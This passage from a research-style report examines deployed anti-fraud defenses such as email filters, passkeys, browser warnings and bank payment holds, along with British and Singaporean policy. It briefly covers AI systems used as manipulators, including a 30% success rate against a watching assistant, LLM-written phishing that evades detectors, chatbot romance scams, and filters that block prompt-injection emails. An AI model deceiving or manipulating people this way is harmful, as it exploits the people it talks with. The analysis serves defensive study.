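People still have to decide whether to listen to the assistant. In the warden experiment, the manipulator succeeded in 30% of conversations that an assistant was watching. Simulated users followed the advice more faithfully and did better. An assistant with the power to block would not need its user's agreement, but each false alarm would stop something the user wanted to do.

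## Deployed systems: message filters and phishing-resistant login

An assistant that only gives advice fails whenever its user ignores the advice. Email filters and the newest login systems mostly act without the user's input, and technology companies already run them for billions of people. Filters do well against crude phishing sent in bulk and much worse against messages written for one person. Passkeys, a replacement for passwords, are a stronger defense because a deceived user has no secret to give away. Neither filters nor passkeys can stop a victim who has decided to send a scammer money.

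### How an email filter works

If a criminal sends the email about the changed vacation policy to everyone at a company, it normally has to get past several checks. Rozema and Davis list most of them in their account of corporate defenses.

1. Sender authentication. The receiving server tests whether the email really comes from the domain it claims, such as example.com. Under a standard called SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the owner has published. DMARC connects these checks to the address the reader sees, because the domain in the "From" line has to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.
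2. Reputation. The filter looks up the history of the sending server, the domain and any linked websites. A domain that someone registered yesterday, or that sent spam last week, counts against the email.
3. Content and links. Software scores the wording, opens attachments in an isolated environment and inspects the pages behind the links. Some services also rewrite each link so that they can check the page again when the reader clicks, since an attacker may put up the fake login page only after delivery.
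4. Removal after delivery. When employees report the email, security staff confirm that it is phishing, delete the other copies and add its sender and links to a blocklist.

Sender authentication stops outsiders from using a company's exact address, but not from using a similar one. A thief who registers example-hr.com can publish a list of servers for that domain, sign the mail with a matching key and pass all three tests. Mail from a hijacked account also passes, because it comes from the right server. The later steps have to catch both kinds of message.

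A filter has a great advantage over a training course because its operator can change it for every mailbox at once. It can also protect AI models as well as people. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its mail filter would start blocking emails that contain prompt injections, so that an AI assistant never reads them.

### What the operators report

The largest figures come from the companies that run the filters. Microsoft (2025) reported screening an average of 5 billion emails a day. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion phishing threats from April to June 2026, down from 8.3 billion in the previous three months. If the daily volume of mail had not changed much, the filter identified roughly one email in 60 as phishing.

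Outsiders can't check these totals, which include only the phishing that Microsoft recognized. A drop in the total could mean that criminals sent less phishing or that the filter missed more of it.

In a separate comparison of its Defender filter with rival products, Microsoft (2026) does try to count misses, meaning threats that a product fails to detect before delivery. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best rival. This percentage does not show how much phishing reaches people's inboxes. Microsoft, which sells Defender, also designed and ran the comparison.

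Some customers add another company's filter on top of Defender. These extra filters increased detection of malicious mail by an average of only 0.13%, compared with about 17% for promotional mail. There may have been little phishing left to catch, or the filters may all have missed the same messages.

Microsoft says that, in these combined systems, Defender accounted for 96% of the malicious mail removed after delivery. This seems to be Microsoft's share of all the removals, not the share of delivered phishing that it eventually removes, so the figure would exclude any email that neither filter ever recognized.

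### AI-written phishing in independent tests

Filters have done much worse against tailored messages in independent tests. Czybik and colleagues also tested the commercial spam filter and network security system at the German university where they ran their field trial, and the two systems flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails. Human-written emails got through as easily as AI-written ones, so AI authorship doesn't explain the failure. If the researchers sent the emails from the same training platform as in the trial, the sender had no record of malicious activity, which would have made the emails harder to detect.

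In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara, Modesti and Golightly tested consumer mail services with 63 phishing emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Teesside University's summary, Outlook let 96% of them through and Gmail 86%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also flagged between 58% and 66% of harmless AI-written emails as spam. It caught more phishing mainly because it had a lower threshold for flagging any email. Its sensitivity (d′) was only about 1, no better than that of the invented employee before any training.

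No mail service could stay in business if it rejected 60% of its customers' ordinary mail, so Yahoo's filter was probably reacting partly to something else about the test, such as an unfamiliar sender. The test included only 63 phishing emails, so it is better evidence that AI-written phishing can get through than of how often it does.

The same researchers trained a detector on features of writing style, such as how often an email uses imperatives and how complex its sentences are. It classified 96% of their emails correctly. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this detector and nine others without retraining any of them. In eight of their settings, the style detector scored between 0.00 and 0.23, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its earlier success evidently depended on the emails it was trained on.

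Nine of the ten detectors did worse on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best detector for human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages came from different collections, so AI authorship may explain only part of the drop.

Two better-controlled comparisons by Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can easily change the detection rate, and that a filter that does well against one LLM can fail against another. They had the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways, and detection rates differed between the versions. They also gave six LLMs the same instructions for writing phishing messages. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek's model, while the style detector caught 87.8%, though the style detector's low overall score suggests that it also flagged many harmless messages.

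The messages that detectors missed often lacked the usual warning signs. Among the most freely rewritten messages, the missed ones were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or an account. Persuasive wording also became a weaker clue, because LLMs made harmless messages more persuasive too, often by a larger amount.

Chen and colleagues mainly tested text analysis, which is one part of a working filter. Deployed systems can also use the sender's history and other people's reports, and rewording a message doesn't affect these.

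### Why bulk mail is easier to stop

When an attacker sends the same email to many people, the filter has many chances to learn to recognize it, and a single early report may be enough to delete the remaining copies. If an LLM writes a different email to each employee, a report identifies only the reported email unless the emails have something else in common.

Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names in their own campaign would have exposed it to anyone who knew to look for them. Attackers can easily change an email's wording, but setting up new domains, servers and fake login pages takes more work. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that attackers already seem to be using AI to test which wordings get past defenses and attract the most clicks. Filters will probably have to rely less on an email's wording and more on where it comes from and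 where its links lead.

A slow scam gives a filter even less to work with, because it may contain no link or attachment for weeks. In the test by Gressel and colleagues, moderation tools flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations for the right reason. Adnan and colleagues' system does better because it follows the whole conversation. It caught 126 scams in their mixed collection, 94 of them from the conversation and only 32 from a single message. It typically flagged the romance scams by the sixth message of a conversation that ran to 469.

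An email provider can't filter a scammer's messages if the scammer moves the victim to another app. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted chat service can't filter them either, because it has no access to them. The filtering software has to run where the conversation is readable, which is usually on the victim's phone.

### Scam detection for calls and texts

Scammers are also calling people at work more often. Microsoft says there were nearly ten times as many weekly attempts at malicious calls over Teams, its workplace chat service, at the end of June 2026 as in mid-2025.

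The simplest phone defenses resemble the reputation check for email. Mobile networks compare an incoming number with records of past abuse and may display a label such as "Scam Likely" before the user answers. This works poorly when the number is new or faked.

On supported phones, Google's Scam Detection uses an AI model to analyze what is said in calls from people who are not in the user's contacts. If the model detects a pattern typical of fraud, such as a supposed delivery company asking for payment in gift cards, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning, and the user decides whether to hang up. The analysis takes place on the phone, and Google says it does not store the audio or send it to its servers. When Google launched the feature, users had to turn it on for calls, and the phone played a beep to notify the other person that it was active.

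A similar system in Google's messaging app scans conversations with unknown senders. It can warn the user when a chat that began innocently becomes suspicious, and the user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. For calls, Apple's iPhone can instead ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason before it rings, so the owner can read the answer without talking to the caller. This removes some of the pressure on the owner, although a scammer can still lie about both.

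No public trial seems to have compared the losses of people who have these features with those of similar people who do not. Companies more often publish how many suspicious calls and messages they have blocked, but this does not measure money saved, because most people would have ignored most of them. Google could get much better evidence by turning the feature on for a random half of willing users and asking both halves about fraud a year later.

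False alarms will limit how forceful such warnings can be. Adnan and colleagues' system wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless conversations, or 2.7%. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week with strangers would get about one false alarm a month. That may be tolerable if the phone only shows a warning, but much less so if it ends the call. Real calls from a bank's fraud department are especially hard to judge because, like fake ones, they concern stolen cards and urgent decisions.

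### How a passkey login works

A user can type a password into any page, including a fake one. Text-message codes have the same weakness, because a fake login page can ask for the code and pass it to the real site before it expires.

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, called keys, that a device creates for one website. The site stores the public key. The private key stays on the device or in a password manager, along with the domain of the site it belongs to. A login then works like this:

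1. The site sends the browser a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks which domain it is connected to and looks for a passkey for that domain.
3. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, which unlocks the private key on the device.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a block of data that includes the challenge and identifies the site.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the challenge and the domain are its own, and logs the user in.

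Suppose an employee clicks the vacation-policy link and is convinced the fake login page is real. The page is at example-hr.com, and the passkey is for example.com, so the browser finds no matching passkey at step two. The attacker can fetch a real challenge from the company's site and pass it along, but the browser will still look for a passkey for the fake domain. The employee can't type the private key or read it out over the phone, because she never sees it. If the attacker got a signature made for the fake domain, the real site would reject it at step five. An old signature wouldn't work either, because every login uses a new challenge.

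A security key is a small device that performs the same steps when the user plugs it in or taps it against a phone. Its private key cannot leave the device. Passkeys on phones and laptops usually sync through an account with a company such as Apple or Google, so people can replace a lost phone without losing their logins. Syncing also makes that account a more valuable target.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed known attacks on passkeys and added some of their own. They found that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that passkeys' claimed resistance to phishing largely holds.

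Passkeys stop a whole class of attack, whatever story the attacker tells, which comes close to what parameterized queries did for SQL injection. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy, so in this one respect people can have better protection than AI models do.

### Adoption and results

Most of the figures on adoption come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops and promotes the standard. FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account and 49% used passkeys regularly when they could. According to *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026), a research firm conducted the interviews online, so people who rarely use the internet were probably underrepresented.

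Company records are more informative about behavior, though less representative. In the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 93% of accounts at the participating companies could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. If all accounts sign in equally often, people with a passkey use it for about 72% of their sign-ins. The data came from a confidential survey of nine FIDO Alliance members, which are presumably ahead of most companies in adopting passkeys.

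The participating companies also reported that sign-ins with passkeys had a 30% higher success rate than those with traditional multi-factor login, such as a password plus a code. This advantage is unusual, because security measures tend to inconvenience honest users, and it gives companies a commercial reason to adopt passkeys.

The best-known evidence on phishing itself comes from employers that require security keys. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring them in early 2017. Nobody outside Google can verify this, but a criminal campaign in 2022 allows a comparison. The attackers texted employees of many companies links to fake login pages. According to Rozema and Davis, the group behind this and later campaigns compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organizations.

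Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was one of the targets. It reported that three of its employees had typed their passwords into the fake page, but that the attackers could not log in without the employees' security keys. The comparison with other targets is not controlled, because a company that requires security keys probably has other good defenses. Even so, the keys explain why the attackers could not log in, and it would be hard to get the same result by teaching people to recognize fake pages.

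### Ways around a passkey

Attackers can try to avoid the passkey. Many sites still accept a password as a backup, so attackers can use a fake page to tell people that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for their password. This request won't look strange as long as a substantial share of sign-ins use other methods. A company gets the full protection of passkeys only when it turns off the weaker methods.

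An organization that adopts phishing-resistant login must then decide how to restore access for people who lose their devices. If its help desk will do this for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, an attacker can deceive the help desk instead of the account's owner. The group behind the 2022 text messages reportedly used this method in 2023 against the casino company MGM Resorts, which lost an estimated $100 million. Stricter recovery rules would help, but they would also lock out more honest people, so the organization still faces a trade-off between missed attacks and false positives, now at the help desk instead of the login page.

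An attacker can also bypass the passkey check by stealing the session token, the data a site gives the browser after login to keep the user logged in. Malicious software on the computer can copy the token, which the thief can then use to access the account. Sites can reduce the danger by ending sessions sooner or by tying the token to a key on the user's device.

Some attacks take place on the genuine site. Many services let people connect a television or a program to their account by entering a short code. A scammer can request a code on his own computer and persuade the victim to enter it. When she logs in with her passkey at the correct address and approves the connection, the site gives the scammer's computer access to her account. The passkey works as designed, but it only confirms who is logging in and where, not whether she understands what she is approving.

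Payments are the hardest case. A woman who believes she is investing with a friend logs in to her real bank with her passkey and sends the money herself, so the scammer never needs access to her account. Better login security may push criminals toward such scams by making stolen passwords less useful.

### Which decisions a machine can take over

The most reliable deployed defenses leave the user the least to decide. With passkeys, people don't have to judge whether a page is genuine, and an email filter can remove a message before anyone reads it. But a phone warning works only if someone heeds it in the middle of a conversation, possibly with a person she trusts.

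Passkeys can take over the user's decision because the browser checks an exact condition, whether it is connected to the domain the passkey belongs to. A customer almost never has a good reason to log in to her bank at any other domain, so the browser can refuse without causing many false positives.

Other decisions have no such test. Software could block payments to investment firms that lack a license, but it would also block some honest investments, and a scammer could ask the victim to pay a private person instead. Friendships are harder to screen, because a scammer's early messages may be the same as a real friend's. For beliefs, a technical block would be undesirable even if it worked, because secretly keeping people from hearing certain arguments would bypass their judgment, which is the usual complaint about manipulation.

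Defenses can still limit the damage from a bad decision. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each work account only the access it needs and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely between systems. An employee who falls for a tailored email then exposes a few files instead of the whole company. A person sending her own savings to a scammer has no employer to restrict her access, so any limit has to apply to the payment.

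## Deployed systems: browser warnings and payment delays

A bank often can't tell whether a customer is paying a friend or a scammer, so it can't refuse every risky payment. It can instead ask a question, show a warning or hold the money for a few days. Warnings have worked fairly well in web browsers, where most people turn back from a suspected phishing page. Results for payments are mixed. In Britain, losses to scams that divert money meant for someone else have halved since 2021, but losses to scams in which the victim meant to pay the recipient have grown by almost as much.

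### How friction is meant to work

Scammers hurry their victims because someone who stops to think may call a relative. A payment delay removes that pressure and gives other people a chance to step in. When the British government proposed longer payment holds in March 2024, a Treasury minister said they would give banks and police time to "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

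Extra time can also help when the victim never doubts the scammer, because the bank may learn of the fraud in the meantime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a property buyer in Missouri who, in March 2025, sent more than $1.3 million to an account that scammers were using. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the freeze and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

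Payment holds also delay honest customers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software holds 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the honest ones. Out of a million payments, it would hold 80 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 honest ones. The average fraudulent payment by a deceived customer is about £1,110, based on figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). If every hold saved the victim's money, the bank would prevent about £89 in losses for each honest customer delayed, or £22 if only one victim in four listened. Most people would accept a short delay to a birthday present to prevent losses of that size, but a home buyer who missed a deadline could lose far more.

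### Browser warnings

Browsers check the pages people visit against lists of known phishing and malware sites. If a page is listed, the browser covers it with a warning, and the user can go back or continue. Early warnings were easy to ignore. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) cites a study in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site and entered their passwords. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) reports that all major browsers have since adopted warnings that interrupt the user.

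The best-known field study, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), used data from Firefox and Chrome to see how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* lists side by side the rates at which each browser's users ignored them. An SSL warning means the browser could not confirm that the connection was secure.

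| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | 10% | 25% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

Chrome users were almost three times as likely to ignore an SSL warning as a phishing warning. False alarms probably explain much of this, since many SSL warnings came from harmless sites with faulty settings. The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret, because their warnings looked different and users had chosen their own browser. Ignoring a warning is also not always a mistake, since a user may have good reason to trust the site.

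These rates are too old to describe today's browsers. According to Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt*, a page that lists Felt's publications, later redesigns led more people to heed the warnings, although earlier research suggested that many still did not understand them. People who turn back without understanding a warning are just as safe as those who understand it, unless a scammer on the phone tells them to click "continue".

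Repetition weakens warnings. Ebert et al. describe a brain-imaging experiment in which participants' response to a security warning dropped the second time they saw it and kept dropping with each repetition. People who get used to ignoring one warning may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. Phishing warnings have an advantage because most people rarely see one.

Browser warnings are also easier to follow than payment warnings. Someone who lands on a fake parcel-delivery page has no attachment to it and loses almost nothing by leaving. To heed a payment warning, a woman may have to doubt a man she has been talking to for months.

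### Checking the payee's name

When a British customer sets up a new payment, her bank checks whether the name she typed matches the name on the receiving account and warns her before she pays if it doesn't. This check is called confirmation of payee, and the largest banks introduced it in 2020. It helps because an email saying that a supplier has changed banks may read the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it, but the thief's account is usually in a different name.

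UK Finance, the banks' trade body, distinguishes two groups of scams in which customers send the money themselves. In the first, a thief diverts a payment that the victim meant for a real company, a colleague or her own bank. In the second, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, such as an online seller or a supposed lover, but that person is dishonest. The table shows the total losses for each group in millions of pounds.

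| Year | Diverted payments | Dishonest payees | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 | 201 | 421 |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 583 |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 485 |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 460 |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 484 |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 576 |

This pattern is consistent with what the name check can detect. A fake investment firm can open an account in its own name, so the check will show a match. UK Finance says people who trust such a payee are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

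The table can't show how much of the fall in diverted payments is due to the check. Comparable figures start in 2020, the year the check began, so there is no earlier baseline, and losses rose the next year. UK Finance also credits advertising and on-screen warnings for the drop in scams by callers who claim to be from the police or the victim's bank. Losses to these scams fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. It is easier to warn people about these scams than about investment scams. A real bank never asks customers to move their money to a "safe account", so the advice to refuse is right for everyone, but advice to avoid new investments would often be wrong.

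Showing payers the recipient's name is useful only if the recipient can't make it up. Singapore's PayNow transfer service let customers choose a nickname, which scammers could use to pose as a real person or organization. Banks there dropped the feature for retail customers in June 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

### Britain's power to hold payments

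British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to make or refuse a payment, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024) explains. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three more business days.

The rule is designed to limit the harm to honest customers. A bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud in the individual case and can't use the power against whole categories of payment. It normally has to tell the customer by the end of the next business day why it is holding the money and what information would help it decide. It also has to cover any interest or late fees that the delay causes. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) notes that the power applies only to payments in pounds within the UK, and not to card payments.

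Even so, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's estimates of what new rules will cost, approved the Treasury's assessment only after it was revised to address the costs to businesses, as the committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) shows.

In 2025, the first full year of the new power, losses rose by 19%, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. They might have risen more without the power. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after an investment scam began, so some of the 2025 losses came from payments made before the power took effect.

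A proper evaluation would need to show how many payments banks held, how many of those were fraudulent and how many customers went ahead anyway. When the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, consulted on guidance for the new power, many respondents asked how it planned to evaluate and monitor the results. A bank could test whether holding payments reduces losses by holding a random half of those its software flags as borderline, then comparing the losses in the two halves a year later.

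Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes a more favorable assessment of other policies from the same period, including a rule that makes banks repay many victims. An independent report for the payments regulator found that these policies reduced losses by £73 million in their first year. UK Finance's figures, however, show a 20% rise in losses even for Faster Payments, the ordinary domestic transfers that the policies cover. UK Finance also counts other kinds of payments, but that can explain only part of the difference at most. Both results could be right if the £73 million is relative to what losses would have been without the policies, or if the two sources measured different months.

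Bank staff can also slow payments in person. Under the Banking Protocol, employees call the police if they suspect a scam. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to a branch for another £15,000, while the roofers waited outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested both men. UK Finance says the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. But only 6% of losses to scams of this kind now go through branches, while more than half go through banking apps, where customers don't deal with staff in person.

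### How fraud moves

Criminals may respond to a defense by avoiding it. In 2025, the number of fraudulent payments between accounts at the same British bank rose by 269%, and the number of fraudulent payments sent abroad rose by 106%. Which? (2026), a consumer group, points out that the repayment rule covers neither kind. The power to hold payments doesn't cover foreign transfers either.

This looks like displacement, but it can explain only a small part of the overall rise. Losses through these two routes grew by £22 million, compared with £77 million through Faster Payments.

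It is harder to judge whether criminals switched from one kind of scam to another. Between 2021 and 2025, losses from diverted payments fell by £145 million and losses to dishonest payees rose by £138 million, roughly what a switch would produce. But in 2025 alone, losses from diverted payments fell by £21 million while losses to dishonest payees rose by £113 million, so most of that year's increase must have another cause.

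Friction can also change the pattern of fraud without much reducing total losses. Many banks ask customers for a one-time passcode when they shop online, and criminals now persuade people to give them the code. UK Finance says that security steps like passcodes have still lowered the average loss. For online and other remote purchases with stolen card details, the average loss fell from £300 per case in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses fell only from £432 million to £424 million.

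British fraud losses have also shifted toward payments that criminals persuade victims to make. From 2020 to 2025, losses from these payments rose by 37%, while losses from payments that criminals made themselves fell by 10%, to £703 million. This supports the claim that protection of people lags, although payments that criminals make themselves still cause larger losses and often involve some deception too.

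### Singapore's police orders

Singapore has gone further than Britain. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe a scammer is deceiving, even if that person insists nothing is wrong. These orders are a last resort for people who ignore every warning, and each lasts up to 30 days at first.

Losses have fallen since then. They totaled S$1.11 billion in 2024 and S$913.1 million in 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026). In the first half of 2026, losses fell 17.9% from a year earlier, to S$410.6 million, and the number of cases fell 14.4%, according to the Singapore Police Force.

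It is hard to know how much of this is due to the orders. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) shows that cases had already dropped by 26% in the first half of 2025, before the power took effect. At about the same time, Singapore also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, limited how many SIM cards a person could hold, blocked tens of thousands of websites and phone lines, and introduced caning for scammers. Scam cases that began with a phone call fell by 49%, which seems more likely to be due to measures against the calls than to holds on bank accounts.

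The loss figures also change after publication. The police first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, as The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reports. For the first half of 2025, they initially reported S$456.4 million, a drop of 12.6%, but now give S$500.2 million, a drop of 4.3%. The 17.9% fall in 2026 was calculated from a new figure and a revised one, so it may shrink as well. The fall is 10% if we use the figures first published for 2025 and 2026.

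Some scams in Singapore rely little on bank transfers. Victims hand cash, gold or luxury watches to couriers, or give up a bank card and its PIN. A bank can still question a large withdrawal, but it can't get back gold that a victim has already handed over.

### Victims who defend the scam

A bank that questions a payment relies on the customer to answer honestly, but scammers prepare their victims for these questions. Some pose as police officers and ask the victim to help with an undercover investigation of fraud at her branch. She has a reason to lie to the cashier and may see a warning from the staff as part of the crime. If she says she is paying a builder, the bank may release the money and record the payment as genuine until she discovers the scam.

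Other victims have nothing to hide because they don't suspect anything. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% did not know it was a scam. One man was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account. The FBI estimates that these contacts saved the victims $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each, but that depends on how much more they would have sent, which nobody can know. Still, the program suggests that outsiders can interrupt even a slow scam if they find the victim instead of waiting for one obviously risky payment.

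Speed matters after money is stolen. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. But that $1.16 billion was only about 6% of the losses people reported that year. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which is much harder to recover than a bank transfer.

### How much fraud involves AI

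People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI classed 22,364 of the roughly one million complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893.3 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses.

A complaint gets this label if it mentions artificial intelligence. Someone who spent weeks chatting with an LLM she took for a man probably won't mention AI, so her loss won't be counted. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI even if the criminals used none. The figure can therefore be too high or too low, but it is probably much too low. The FBI says many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. If AI had played a part in a quarter of investment-fraud losses, those losses alone would come to $2.2 billion.

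The overall total is also too low, because many victims never report. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, says the FBI's figures are likely only a fraction of the true cost. The AI figure can't show a trend yet, because the FBI's tables have no equivalent for 2023 or 2024. If it rises next year, that could mean more AI fraud or just more victims mentioning AI.

### Friction for persuasive chatbots

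A hold on a bank transfer works the same way whether a person or an LLM wrote the scam messages. But it may be hard to decide which payments to hold. The average British romance scam involves 9.7 payments of about £640 each, and the early ones are often smaller. A bank that held every such payment would delay many real gifts and loans. Because an LLM can keep up a friendship cheaply, a scammer who used one could still profit while asking for even less each time.

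A hold also stops only the payment. The scammer can keep talking to the victim for all three days, and a chatbot can answer her at any hour. If nobody else talks to her, she may be more determined to pay when the hold ends than when it began.

Political persuasion may involve no transaction to delay. A developer could slow the conversation instead, but when Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and length, it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The developer could also add alerts during the conversation, like the barking dog's, but people would get used to frequent alerts, as they do to browser warnings. A voter can't postpone an election to let the effect fade, and although it does weaken with time, the researchers measured it again only after several months, so their results don't show how much it weakens in three days.

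Shopping does have an obvious moment for a delay, since a store could make customers wait before paying or let them cancel afterward. But this might not help much either, because a cooling-off period protects people who come to regret a choice, and few shoppers in the bookstore experiment regretted theirs, even after learning how the chatbot had steered them.

Friction seems more promising for actions that are hard to undo, such as emptying a savings account or installing an app at the request of a new online friend. A phone could make its owner wait a day before installing an app from an unknown developer, or prompt her to check with someone she knows in person. That would give her a second opinion without the phone scanning her conversations or determining whether her new friend was real.

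## Laws and company policies: who has to fix the problem

A phone maker that added such a delay would annoy some customers, and the money the delay saved would belong to other people. Employers, banks and AI developers all have duties to protect people, so the common explanation for the lag, that nobody who could protect people has to, is only partly right. But they can meet many of these duties by following a procedure, whether or not anyone ends up safer. The main exception is a British rule that makes payment firms repay many victims of deception, and losses to the scams it covers seem to have fallen.

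### Why people ignore security advice

Users bear some of the responsibility themselves, since companies and governments give them long lists of precautions. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users are usually right to ignore them. Suppose that each victim of an attack loses H in a year, and that some advice lowers the share of users who become victims by Δp. The advice is worth following, for users as a whole, only if

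cost per user < Δp × H.

Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage. On those figures, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Even advice that ended phishing would have to take less than 0.4 seconds a day to save users time.

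He counted time because banks covered most of the stolen money. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days, even if she had been careless. If users had borne all the phishing losses, which he estimated at $60 million a year, the annual cost would have been 33 cents per American adult online.

Many of today's largest losses come from payments that victims make themselves, which the $50 limit doesn't cover. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, or roughly $77 per American adult. At $14.50 an hour, the value Herley gave to users' time, that equals about 53 seconds a day. This is a rough estimate, because the total leaves out unreported losses and includes some business losses. A daily minute of vigilance would still cost more than it saved, but a short rule about rare, large payments could easily be worthwhile.

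Herley recommended dropping outdated advice and aiming the rest at the people most at risk, because everyone has to make the effort to follow general advice but it only helps people who would otherwise become victims.

### Training as proof of compliance

At work, however, the employer pays for the employee's time and bears much of the loss from a break-in, so it should want to drop a course that doesn't work. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, the courses made no detectable difference to the failure rate, but the company had legal reasons to run them anyway, which can make such courses difficult to drop.

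In the United States, the federal health-privacy rules known as HIPAA require hospitals to run a security awareness and training program for their whole workforce. An auditor can easily check who has finished a course, but it is much harder to check whether the course made anyone safer, because the share of employees who click on a simulated phishing email depends heavily on which email is used. After a breach, completion records help an employer show that it did what the rules required, even if nobody learned anything.

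Employers may also sincerely believe in training, since the early research was favorable. But a one-hour course for 10,000 employees takes more than five working years of staff time. Although someone is clearly responsible for protecting these employees, that person only has to hold the course, whether or not it works.

### Making payment firms repay victims

Britain's repayment rule is about results. It took effect in October 2024 and covers domestic bank transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, sets out its main terms:

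- The victim's payment firm must normally repay her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money bears half the cost.
- The victim's firm may deduct up to £100. It may refuse to pay if she did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. It can do neither if she was vulnerable in a way that made it materially harder to protect herself.
- The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

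The cap affects fewer than 1% of eligible claims. The exclusions matter more, because a scammer can tell the victim to use a kind of payment that is excluded.

Many large banks had already agreed to repay victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it repaid 68% of what their customers lost, while the others repaid 17%. Firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing, although they had opened the thieves' accounts.

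The share of losses repaid has since risen from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026) puts the share higher, at 88% (£316 million) over the first 18 months, and the PSR's announcement of the evaluation gives 97% for claims within the rule's scope. The 65% figure is more useful to someone who doesn't know whether her claim will qualify, because it includes losses that firms did not have to repay. That figure ranges from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms record their data differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the victim had not taken enough care, while others rejected none for that reason.

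### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. UK Finance's figures show losses rising in 2025, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. When Frontier Economics dated claims in a comparable way and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

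It is harder to show that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no control group. The best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose from the rule improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money for their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule, since firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year.

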